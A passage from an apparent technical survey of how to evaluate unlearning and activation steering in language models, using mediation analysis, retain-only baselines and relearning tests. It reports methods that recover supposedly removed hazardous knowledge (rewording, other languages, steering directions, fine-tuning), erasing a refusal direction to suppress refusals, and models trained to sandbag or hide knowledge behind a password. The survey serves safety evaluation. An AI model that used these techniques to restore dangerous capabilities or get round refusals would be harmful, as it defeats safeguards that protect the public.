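Lee and colleagues tested the UDS against 19 other metrics on models with one billion parameters, using TOFU, a standard set of questions about invented authors. Thirty of the models had learned the forget set and 30 had not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the UDS scored 0.971 at telling the two groups apart. The best metric based on the models' answers scored 0.947, and the logit lens scored 0.927. A measure of the overall similarity between two models' activations scored only 0.648, since unlearning can rearrange activations without removing anything.

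The stability test used 150 unlearned models made with eight methods, altered by rounding their weights and by brief further training. The UDS again had the best combined result.

The first test used 60 models that had either learned the facts or never seen them, so the correct classification was known. It was not known for the 150 unlearned models, so the test shows that the score can detect when knowledge is absent but doesn't guarantee that it can detect when knowledge is suppressed.

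The score could also be wrong for RMU, which pushes activations in a random direction. Patching these activations into the original model may lower the probability of the right answer as much as patching in activations that lack the fact, and the score would count this as erasure. Because the ratio is limited to 1, activations that do far more harm than the retain-only ones get the same score as them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also checking general ability.

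Scores for individual facts are often more informative than the average. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, while questions about names, titles and other facts all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" contradicts a "yes" but is not particularly related to a person's name, so training could change the output without changing the model's knowledge of the name.

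The cutoff between models that have the knowledge and models that lack it was set at 0.77. Two of the eight methods scored above it when each used the settings that did best on the other measures. SimNPO scored 0.739 and RMU scored 0.667. These scores come from testing a small model on invented authors, and the methods may rank differently on WMDP.

The need for a retain-only model also limits the score's use on hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues found that leaving out the first stage hardly changed the ranking of the 150 models (a correlation of 0.994). Without that stage, however, the score has no fixed upper limit, so a developer could tell which of two unlearned models has lost more knowledge, but not whether either has lost enough.

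### The donor may supply the answer

If an unlearned model answers correctly when given the original model's activations, it may still store the fact and have needed only a usable representation of the question, which the activations supplied. But the activations may already have contained the answer, in which case the model could answer correctly even if unlearning had removed the fact completely.

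Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that an unlearning test should add as little information as possible to the model, and they show how little is enough to invalidate the test. In one published attack, a computer-generated prefix of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's score on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55 per cent. Specifying that many right answers takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500, so the prefix could in principle have contained the answers.

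To test whether this can happen in practice, Feng and colleagues used a model that had memorised the test to make a prefix. They then gave the prefix to the ordinary version of that model, which had undergone no unlearning, and its score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The prefix may have drawn out knowledge the model already had, but a similar rise in an unlearned model would look like proof that unlearning had failed. Activation patching is far more open to this objection because a patch copies thousands of numbers for every token of every question, when two bits are enough to specify the right choice among four options.

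The experiment Kim and colleagues used to prepare TULIP isolates the problem. Copying a single activation from the donor model at the last token raised the retain-only model's accuracy from 61 to 100 per cent. The retain-only model had never seen the facts, so the donor must have supplied them. Its later layers only had to turn a finished answer into a word, which any competent model can do.

Kim and colleagues contrast this with ordinary patching, where the recipient knows or may know the fact. A right answer then doesn't show whether the fact came from the patch or from the recipient's own later layers. The UDS has the same problem, since its recipient is the original model, whose later attention heads can still attend to unpatched tokens. The first stage partly corrects for this because the recipient has the same access to those tokens when the donor is the retain-only model.

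For patches in the other direction, the retain-only model offers a similar correction. An evaluator can give the same original activations to the unlearned model and to the retain-only one, and compare:

Evidence of retained knowledge at layer l = score of the unlearned model with the patch − score of the retain-only model with the patch

In the last layers, both models will answer correctly, so the difference between them will be near zero. A positive difference in earlier layers would mean that the unlearned model added something that a model without the knowledge could not. Jang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a retrained network, which recovered about as well as the suppressed ones. Hong and colleagues had no such reference model, so the high recovery they found in the last layers could have come largely from the donor.

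### Shuffled answers

Sharma and Trivedi tested where the answers in their own experiment came from. They gave the original model each question with its four options reordered so that the right answer had a different letter, then patched its activations into the unlearned model, which had read the options in the usual order. With the patch after block 6, the RMU version chose the letter that was right for the original model's order 60.6 per cent of the time, and the letter that was right for its own order 12.6 per cent of the time. The ELM and SimNPO versions behaved the same way. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the original model's activations carried the answer.

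But this result was almost inevitable because the patch replaced the residual stream at every token. The later blocks received nothing that the unlearned model had computed from its own question, including the order of the options. The experiment shows that the model answered the donor's question, but not whether the donor had already computed the answer or had only encoded the question in a form the later blocks could use.

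When they patched only the last token in the RMU model, or the last five, accuracy stayed at about 30 per cent. If the donor had already computed the answer letter by block 6, one would expect to find it near the end of the prompt, where the model has to give its reply. So the later blocks, which RMU had never changed, probably computed the answer from the restored question.

The block swaps support the same conclusion. In the RMU version, the donor's activations after block 6 differ from the recipient's only because of block 6's weights, since blocks 1 to 5 are identical in both models. If block 6 alone had held the facts, restoring a different block could not have recovered them. Yet restoring block 7, with block 6 still changed, brought accuracy to 62 per cent, so the facts must have survived in the changed block 6 or been available elsewhere in the network. The donor objection is much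 weaker here than in TULIP's experiment, where the recipient had never learned the facts. It is stronger for SimNPO than for RMU, because SimNPO changed every block, so a patch in the middle of the network brings in the computation of many original blocks.

### Evidence without a donor

The objection doesn't apply if the evaluator uses nothing from the original model. Sharma and Trivedi trained probes on each model's own activations to pick the right answer, a task on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Probes that predicted the answer's letter scored 67 per cent for the original model, 33 for RMU, 32 for ELM and 53 for SimNPO. Probes that judged each option separately scored higher on the unlearned models, with 48 per cent for RMU, 51 for ELM and 59 for SimNPO. Some of this accuracy may come from clues in the wording of the options, which a probe can learn without any knowledge of biology.

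Accuracy also rose when the activations at one layer were changed in the same way for every question, along a direction computed from the unlearned model alone. On 891 held-out questions, RMU's accuracy rose from 31.0 to 48.9 per cent and ELM's from 24.1 to 39.4, recovering about half of RMU's loss and over a third of ELM's. Random directions of the same size had no effect, and MMLU scores didn't fall. A single direction taken from the model itself can't supply the answers to hundreds of separate questions, so the model must have kept at least some of what it needed to answer them. Part of the gain may still come from restoring ordinary skill at multiple-choice questions, which RMU disrupts when a question is about a hazardous subject.

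*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis from 2024, had already reached a similar view. It describes RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk" whenever the subject is hazardous. Removing the junk made the model coherent again and recovered much, but not all, of the knowledge. The analysis therefore divides RMU's effect into a shallow part, the flooding, and a deeper part that remains once the junk is removed.

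Fixed directions can also recover knowledge after other unlearning methods. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated the questions about invented authors into four more languages and trained models to reply that they did not know. Unlearning mainly changed the later layers and left the early ones, which represent meaning similarly across languages, largely unchanged. A single direction, computed from the difference between the models before and after unlearning, recovered 50 per cent of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90 per cent in Gemma2-9B. The model from before unlearning is still a donor here. But computing the direction didn't require the forgotten data, and the same direction worked across languages, so it more likely removed a general block than supplied particular facts.

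Kim and colleagues tested TULIP by rounding the model's weights, which adds no information about the forget set. TULIP trains the activation at a chosen layer to be perpendicular to the vector for the answer token, so the logit lens shows no trace of the answer at that layer. The model's score for resembling a retain-only model stayed at about 0.9 with 8-bit weights but fell to 0.30 with 4-bit weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that TULIP's change is too narrow to survive 4-bit rounding. If so, TULIP had blocked some of the answers rather than removed them, but rounding could also have made the TULIP and retain-only models differ in ways unrelated to the forgotten facts.

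Some evidence suggests that unlearning can erase knowledge rather than just suppress it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model recognises material that it won't reveal. The test works despite several kinds of concealment. It scored 0.93 on a model that shows its knowledge only after a password and 0.85 on one trained to answer badly on purpose, compared with about 0.30 for material that the models didn't know. After unlearning with RMU, the score for Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown material. When the researchers unlearned only computer security, recognition of that subject fell below the level for unknown material. Recognition of biology and chemistry fell less, and the test could still detect it.

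The study interprets this as erasure, and it does show that RMU differs from training a model to withhold answers. But RMU's push in a random direction could also disturb this readout, just as unlearning made the logit lens misleading in the historical-fiction example. In Zephyr, one direction recovered half of the accuracy lost to RMU, which is hard to explain if the knowledge was gone. Accuracy was still about 16 points below the original model's. The knowledge behind the remaining answers may be lost, or recovering it may need a more specific change than one direction can make.

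## Through which parts of the model does steering act?

Steering is the easiest of the three kinds of intervention to study with mediation analysis, because the treatment is a single known vector. The researcher adds it to the residual stream at a known layer:

h′ = h + α × s

Here h is the ordinary activation, s is the vector and α is its strength. The original model (t = 0) has α = 0, and the steered model (t = 1) has α set to the chosen strength. When both models are given the same text, they are identical before that layer, so every difference in the output comes from the vector.

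Because the weights stay the same, switching off the vector restores the original model at once, so steering can't remove knowledge.

As with ROME, restoring the altered activations only undoes the intervention. The words the model has already written and the later components that take the steering vector as input are more useful mediators.

### A single direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each model's activation space that controls refusal. Erasing this direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

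The word "mediated" in the title refers to the effect of the request, not of steering. Let t be 0 for a harmless request and 1 for a harmful one, and let M be how far the activations point along the direction. Adding the direction measures Y(0, m) − Y(0, M(0)). If m is close to its usual value for harmful requests, this difference approximates the pure natural indirect effect and shows that the direction is sufficient for refusal. Erasing the direction measures the ablation effect Y(1, 0) − Y(1, M(1)) and shows that refusal depends on the direction. Neither result identifies the later components that turn the direction into a refusal.

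Showing that adding a direction is enough to cause refusal also doesn't show that it is the only direction that can. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including dangerous ones, incomplete ones and ones that treat the model as a person. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. Erasing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in the non-safety sets. If the experiment had only added directions, each of the 11 would have looked like the mediator of refusal.

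Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found different directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal.

### The connections that carry a refusal vector

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They steered the models towards refusing harmless requests and towards complying with harmful ones, and kept only the cases where steering succeeded.

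The researchers gave the steered and unsteered models the same text. Wherever the models' next tokens differed, they measured the logit of the steered model's token minus that of the unsteered model's token. They then estimated how much of steering's effect on this margin passed through each connection between components. Their method averages gradients over ten increasing steering strengths, so its estimates tend to fall between the pure and total natural indirect effects.

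To test the most important connections, which they call a circuit, they steered the model while holding every other connection at its unsteered value:

Faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit steered − unsteered margin) / (fully steered margin − unsteered margin)

About 900 of Gemma's 8,790 connections were enough to recover 85 per cent of the effect. Llama needed 11 per cent of its connections and Qwen 8 per cent. Steering only the connections outside the circuit recovered almost nothing. The remaining 15 per cent therefore comes mostly from interaction between the two groups, since it appears only when both can respond.

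In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also compared vectors made by three methods, one that averages activations and two that use training. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent or more. A circuit found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 per cent. All the vectors were applied at the same layer, so the result doesn't show that steering at other layers would use the same connections.

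### Freezing the attention scores

Most of the important connections led to MLPs, to the final output or to the heads' values, which are what the heads copy. Almost none led to the attention scores, which set where the heads read. To check this, Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention scores in the model:

1. Run the model without steering on the text so far, and save its attention scores.
2. Run it with steering on the same text, using the saved scores in every layer, and choose the next token.
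3. Add that token to the text and repeat.

They did the same for the values. In two further tests, they subtracted the vector from the input to the values or the MLPs, but left in any changes that had come through earlier components. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of responses with the intended result, averaged over two sets of requests in each of the three models.

| What steering could not change | Average loss | Range across the six tests |
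|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 8.8 | 3–15 |
| Values | 64.0 | 47–96 |
| Values, direct contribution of the vector only | 47.0 | 17–86 |
| MLPs, direct contribution of the vector only | 45.2 | 23–76 |

When attention scores are the mediator, each loss in the first row is the size of a total natural indirect effect, and the remaining effect is the natural direct effect. In Gemma, for example, the steered model complied with 80 per cent of harmful requests normally and 74 per cent with the scores frozen. If the unsteered model refused them all, the natural direct effect would be 74 of the 80 percentage points. So this kind of steering works mostly by changing what the heads copy and what the MLPs compute, and hardly depends on changing which tokens the heads attend to.

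The losses for scores, values and MLPs add up to 118 points. Blocking either the values or the MLPs can undo the same response, so these losses are not shares of the effect, just as with the blocks that RMU changed.

The frozen scores come from an unsteered run on text that the steered model wrote. If a reply begins with an apology, for example, the unsteered model also attends to that apology. The experiment therefore blocks the vector's immediate influence on attention, but its influence through earlier words remains and counts as part of the direct effect. Cheng and colleagues did not put the steered scores into an unsteered run, so the pure indirect effect remains unknown.

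They tested only refusal, at one layer per model, and attention may matter more for other behaviours. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) reports that steering redirects attention over time in models that process audio. The steering vectors come from contrasting an instruction to focus on the meaningful part of a recording with one to focus on all of it, so one would expect attention to change.

### How the vector changes on its way through the layers

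Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors one layer at a time to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors at many layers improved accuracy by similar amounts, which could mean an early vector turns into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the network.

One layer after a steering vector was added to Qwen, the change in activations still pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8. These similarities then fell, but they stayed above 0.3 and rose again near the final layers. The change soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. Similar gains in accuracy can therefore come from different mechanisms, and a mediation result for a vector at one layer may not hold at another.

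The layer also determines whether steering works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens to measure how often each layer's activations already gave the right answer. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the highest rate in any layer correlated with the strongest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could recover answers to factual questions, but steering there had no effect. A failed attempt at steering is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

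Success is also limited evidence about how the model normally works. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) used prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. It then compared several ways of restoring the right answer, measuring each against the gain from patching the last token's activations from the unshuffled prompt into the chosen layer and all later ones.

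| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

In the first row, an example of denoising, restoring the last token at that layer alone does almost nothing. The steering vector worked there only when it was 77 times as large as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At that size, it pushed the mediator to a value m far from both M(0) and M(1). Similarly, an edit can succeed in a layer that did not supply the original answer.

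In further tests, Shih and colleagues added the vector, then subtracted it a few layers later. Subtracting it early removed the effect, so the intervening layers had not yet turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes the general point that steering may show how to control a model but not how it reasons.

### Steered confidence and the decision to abstain

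Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, estimated mediated effects by regression instead of patching. They gave Gemma 3 27B 500 factual questions, each with four possible answers and the option to abstain. They built a vector from the difference in activations between questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and questions on which its preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this vector at several strengths. The model abstained 66.5 per cent of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence.

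They considered two ways this could happen. Steering might redistribute the model's confidence between answering and abstaining, or it might change the rule that links a given level of confidence to a decision. They measured these as two parallel mediators:

M₁ = change in the highest probability of a real answer − change in the probability of abstaining

M₂ = abstention rate predicted for steered runs − rate predicted for unsteered runs, at the same confidence

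The predictions for M₂ came from curves fitted to the model's decisions. With X as the strength of steering, the regressions were:

M₁ = a₁X and M₂ = a₂X

log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

The products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ are the two indirect effects, and c′ is the direct effect. A separate regression on X alone gave the total effect, −0.82.

| Route | Effect on log-odds | Share of −0.82 |
|---|---|---|
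| Redistributed confidence | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Changed decision rule | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct | −0.32 | 39% |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that redistributed confidence was the main mechanism and that the two mediators account for 93.3 per cent of the total effect. The direct effect is another 39 per cent, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the logistic model, in which adding a predictor can rescale the other coefficients. If the shares are taken from the sum of the three effects (−1.09), the two mediators would account for about 50 and 20 per cent and the direct effect for about 29 per cent.

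The choice of mediators is a bigger problem. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than every real answer. M₁ and the unsteered probabilities for a question therefore determine the decision, apart from ties. If a researcher could hold M₁ at zero, steering would change no decisions, whatever mechanism it used inside the network. The split between the two routes is therefore weak evidence about that mechanism. The large total effect is much stronger evidence that the vector controls abstention, but the vector was built from the preference for answering over abstaining, so it may represent that preference rather than confidence in general.

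Regression also needs assumptions that patching avoids. The researchers set the steering strength but only observed the mediators, so the estimates could be wrong if steering changed some other part of the model that affected both a mediator and the decision. The regression also has no term for an interaction between steering and the mediators.

Patching avoids these assumptions by running the model extra times. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) applies patching to a change of prompt and uses steering to reduce the total effect of that change.

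Patching requires a mediator that researchers can overwrite, such as an activation. In Gemma, a linear probe on the activations just before the answer explained 58 per cent of the variance in confidence. Researchers could steer at an earlier layer, restore only the part of the later activations that the probe uses to its unsteered value, and measure how much of the change in abstention disappears.

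### Effects that pass through the generated text

Some steering works largely by changing the first word the model writes. The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for Qwen mainly made the model more likely to begin its solution with "To". When they added "To" to the prompt of the unsteered model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75 per cent of the vector's gain. This gain approximates the vector's pure natural indirect effect through the first word.

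The text a model writes can also work against steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant subjects while asking them to explain something. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes wrote a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the vector was still active. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of responses, compared with under 1 per cent for four smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

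The off-topic words seem to trigger much of the self-correction. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic beginning, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. So the vector produces the words that prompt a correction, but also makes the correction harder. An experiment that measures only the next token on fixed text would not detect self-correction. Self-correction could weaken the effect of a safety vector during a long answer, although these experiments used vectors chosen to be irrelevant.

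### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering one behaviour often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models, scoring each on a four-point scale. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs tested showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points.

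The side effects of steering are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Developers therefore can't predict side effects just by checking how similar two vectors are, since similarity is the same in both directions. Similarity measures explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects, and a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict how much it would affect refusal.

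Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating what happens to the vector on its way through the model:

Predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector, W is a matrix that predicts activations four or five layers later, and rⱼ is a probe that detects behaviour j in those later activations. The researchers fitted both W and the probes on unsteered text. The forecast is a product of two factors, like the indirect effect in older linear mediation models. But the second factor comes from a correlation in ordinary text, so a probe may detect a behaviour from activations that don't cause it.

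Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method correctly forecast whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected, and that behaviour's average response to other vectors was a better guide to the largest effects than the forecast. Using the change in activations measured during steering instead of the predicted change improved the forecasts only modestly, so most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. Developers could use these forecasts to decide which behaviours to test first, but would still have to run the steered model to measure the effects.

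## Which effect corresponds to genuine removal of a capability?

No single effect corresponds to removal, because the right comparison depends on what the mediator does. If an edit only keeps the model from expressing a capability, the total effect looks like removal, and evaluators need the direct effect to detect the block. If another part of the model takes over the lost function, the direct effect looks like removal, and evaluators need the total effect to see how much of the capability remains. They therefore have to decide which components to hold fixed.

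### A gate and a backup

An invented model scores 80 per cent on a four-choice test of dangerous knowledge, where guessing gives 25. One of its components acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the knowledge reaches the output, and when it is closed, the model can only guess. Developers make an edit that closes the gate and changes nothing else. With the state of the gate as the mediator, M(0) is open and M(1) is closed:

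- Y(0, open) = 80, the original model running normally
- Y(1, closed) = 25, the edited model running normally
- Y(1, open) = 80, the edited model with the gate held open
- Y(0, closed) = 25, the original model with the gate held closed

The total effect is 25 − 80 = −55 points, so the capability appears to be gone in an ordinary test. With the gate held open, the direct effect is 80 − 80 = 0, so anyone who can open the gate can recover the whole capability.

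In the earlier example with a backup route, the direct effect was the misleading one, because it left out the backup's response.

An edit can involve both problems. Suppose the developers close the gate and destroy the model's main store of the knowledge, but a backup could still bring the score to 60. The edited model scores 25 in ordinary use, and also when the evaluator opens the gate but freezes the backup at its original, inactive value. It scores 60 only when the evaluator opens the gate and lets the backup respond. So evaluators should hold gates open and leave alternative routes free. This gives a controlled direct effect with the gate as the only mediator, 60 − 80 = −20, which includes the backup's response.

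A route carries different information for different questions, whereas a gate can take the same setting for every question, so opening it can't supply the answers. By this test, RMU works at least partly as a gate, since changing the unlearned Zephyr's activations along one fixed direction recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Where RMU sends the activations also seems to matter little. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pushed them along a direction associated with truthfulness instead of a random one. Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4 to 28.2 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for a random direction. One would expect this if RMU mainly moves activations to where later layers can't use them.

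### Influence that a direct test misses

Mazhar and Galhotra's *CAFÉ* shows that freezing can hide almost everything an evaluator is looking for. The paper covers feature unlearning, a different kind of unlearning in which an organisation wants a prediction model to stop using some piece of information about each person. In its example, a new policy forbids a model that predicts loan defaults to use an applicant's precise location, but the model still uses commuting distance, which depends on location. The prediction stays the same if an auditor changes the location and freezes the commuting distance, but it changes if the applicant really moves house, because the distance then changes too.

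CAFÉ measures both effects for each person. The treatment here is a change in the feature from one value to another, not the unlearning itself:

Direct influence = change in prediction with all other inputs frozen

Total influence = change in prediction with every input that depends on the feature recomputed

The direct influence is a controlled direct effect. CAFÉ averages the absolute value of the total influence across people, so that a rise for one person can't cancel a fall for another.

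Mazhar and Galhotra tested models trained on data from two standard simulated networks, one about car insurance and one about patient monitoring. When they retrained the models without the forbidden feature, 84 per cent of its influence survived through other inputs in the first network and 93 per cent in the second. All of these retrained models passed four tests of direct influence, but CAFÉ flagged every one. It raised no false alarms on models that used neither the feature nor anything that depended on it. On real census data, CAFÉ estimated that 94 per cent of the influence of sex on predicted income survived retraining, because the model still received data on whether a person was recorded as a husband or a wife.

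The total effect can also mislead. In one constructed case, a feature's influences through two routes were +0.53 and −0.50, so the total was close to zero. An auditor who accepted a small total would have passed a model that still relied heavily on the feature, so CAFÉ can also measure each route separately.

CAFÉ depends on the auditor to declare which inputs the feature affects, so it can't test a path the auditor didn't declare. Mazhar and Galhotra leave language models as an open problem. To change one fact about a person in a text, an auditor would have to decide what else in the text should change with it.

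### A criterion for removal

These cases suggest a criterion. It is a new synthesis, not an established standard in unlearning research:

**For every mediator setting m that the relevant user or attacker could bring about, the treated model should do no better than a retain-only model given the same m.**

With r for the retain-only model, this means:

Y(1, m) ≤ Y(r, m) for every such m

Everything that m does not fix is free to respond, and in ordinary use m fixes nothing. The comparison resembles a controlled direct effect, except that it uses the retain-only model instead of the original model. Some epidemiologists object that natural effects do not correspond to any policy. This comparison avoids that objection because it covers only settings that someone could bring about.

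For the model with the gate, the scores might be:

| Setting | Edited model | Retain-only model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Gate held open | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| Activations that already contain the answers | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The second row shows why the edited model fails. The third row shows how sharing m addresses the donor objection, that a patch may supply the answer itself. Any help from m goes to both models, so it doesn't count as evidence of retained knowledge.

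In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered out documents about dangerous biology. The models lacked much of this knowledge, but they did well on a set of 1,000 questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. So if an unlearned model did equally well with the passage, that would not show that it remembered anything.

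A retain-only model is also a better baseline than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. A model with no hazardous knowledge could learn this shortcut and score well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so an evaluator who compared it with chance would wrongly conclude that it had kept the knowledge.

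Giving two models the same activations may be harder than giving them the same prompt, because models trained separately can represent the same idea along different directions. The retain-only model might then fail because it can't use the other model's activations, even though they contain the answer. Unless both models come from the same pretrained model, the evaluator should apply the same procedure to each, for example by computing a steering direction from each model's own activations.

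A model that training has ruined would also satisfy the inequality, so the evaluator must check abilities that the edit should have preserved. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods tend either to leave knowledge that can be recovered by emphasising certain keywords in the prompt, or to damage the model far beyond the target.

### Someone who can only prompt

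A person who reaches the model through a company's interface can change only the text it receives, but even simple changes can recover some of a capability that seemed to be removed. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested the unlearning methods RMU and LLMU and found that rewording a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold.

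Another simple change is to ask in a different language. Xiang and colleagues taught a model facts about invented authors in German and then unlearned them in English. Its score fell from 16 to 3 on the English questions, but only from 90 to 49 on the German ones. When they used Turkish instead of German, the score on the Turkish questions fell from 99 to 44. About half of the knowledge remained in the language the model had learned it in, and a developer who tested only in English would have missed nearly all of it.

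If no prompt can open a gate, an edit that closes it meets the criterion for users who can only prompt the model. The edit would no longer meet the criterion if the weights became public.

### Someone who can alter activations

A person who has the weights can also overwrite or steer the activations. In Xiang's experiments, intervening on a single direction in the activations reversed much of the unlearning. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found directions by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's, without using any of the training text. Steering along these directions partly restored hazardous knowledge in the RMU version of Zephyr.

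Recovery of this kind still needs to be compared with the same attack's effect on a model trained on data filtered to remove the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations in five layers that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to other questions. The attack was surprisingly effective on their filtered models when the questions were multiple-choice, but it failed when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others. They suspect that the attack had taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If they had attacked only an unlearned model, the same rise in score would have looked like recovered knowledge.

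### Someone who can fine-tune

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so no value of m describes it. The evaluator has to treat it as a further intervention, apply it equally to the treated and retain-only models, and compare how fast they learn:

Score of the treated model after k training steps ≤ score of the retain-only model after the same k steps, for every k the attacker could afford

An older test avoids the need for a retain-only model by never showing the attacker the facts on which it scores the model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition. If a question had had a different answer, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. With U(θ) for the unlearned weights and A for the answer, this means that the two share no mutual information:

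I(U(θ), A) = 0

Nobody can compute this for a real model. Deeb and Roger therefore collected facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of historical events. They unlearned all of them in Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned the model on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. They then calculated:

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts / accuracy of the original model on them, both after the same fine-tuning

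For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three unlearning methods, including RMU. The training facts did not contain the held-out ones, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights.

The result was different for random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model. For these, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove, so tests on invented authors may overstate how well unlearning works on hazardous knowledge from pretraining. As a check, a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent after the same fine-tuning, so learning some birthdays barely helped with the rest.

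Deeb and Roger also tried the test on knowledge that was certainly still in the model. They stored birthdays in the lower half of the model's layers and applied unlearning only to the upper half, as Kaleem later did with birth cities. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and fine-tuning on some of them brought it back to 83 per cent.

The test can reveal hidden knowledge but can't prove there is none, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. If each fact is hidden in a different place, uncovering some facts won't uncover the others. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model fine-tuned on two of five forgotten topics correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. The unlearning method may have erased those three topics or blocked each one separately.

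### Relearning compared with a retain-only model

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, ran the full comparison on a small test case, using Llama-3.2-3B and the standard questions about invented authors. They fine-tuned both the unlearned and the retain-only models on the same data. Their score measures how readily a model reproduces the forgotten answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on retained data | After training on the forget set | After training on both |
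|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.147 |

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model scored slightly lower than the retain-only model, which had never seen the facts. After fine-tuning on both kinds of data, the RMU model scored 0.755 and the retain-only model scored 0.082. Both had received the same examples, so the examples alone can't explain the gap. The result also depended on the choice of attack, since training the RMU model on only one kind of data would have raised its score much less.

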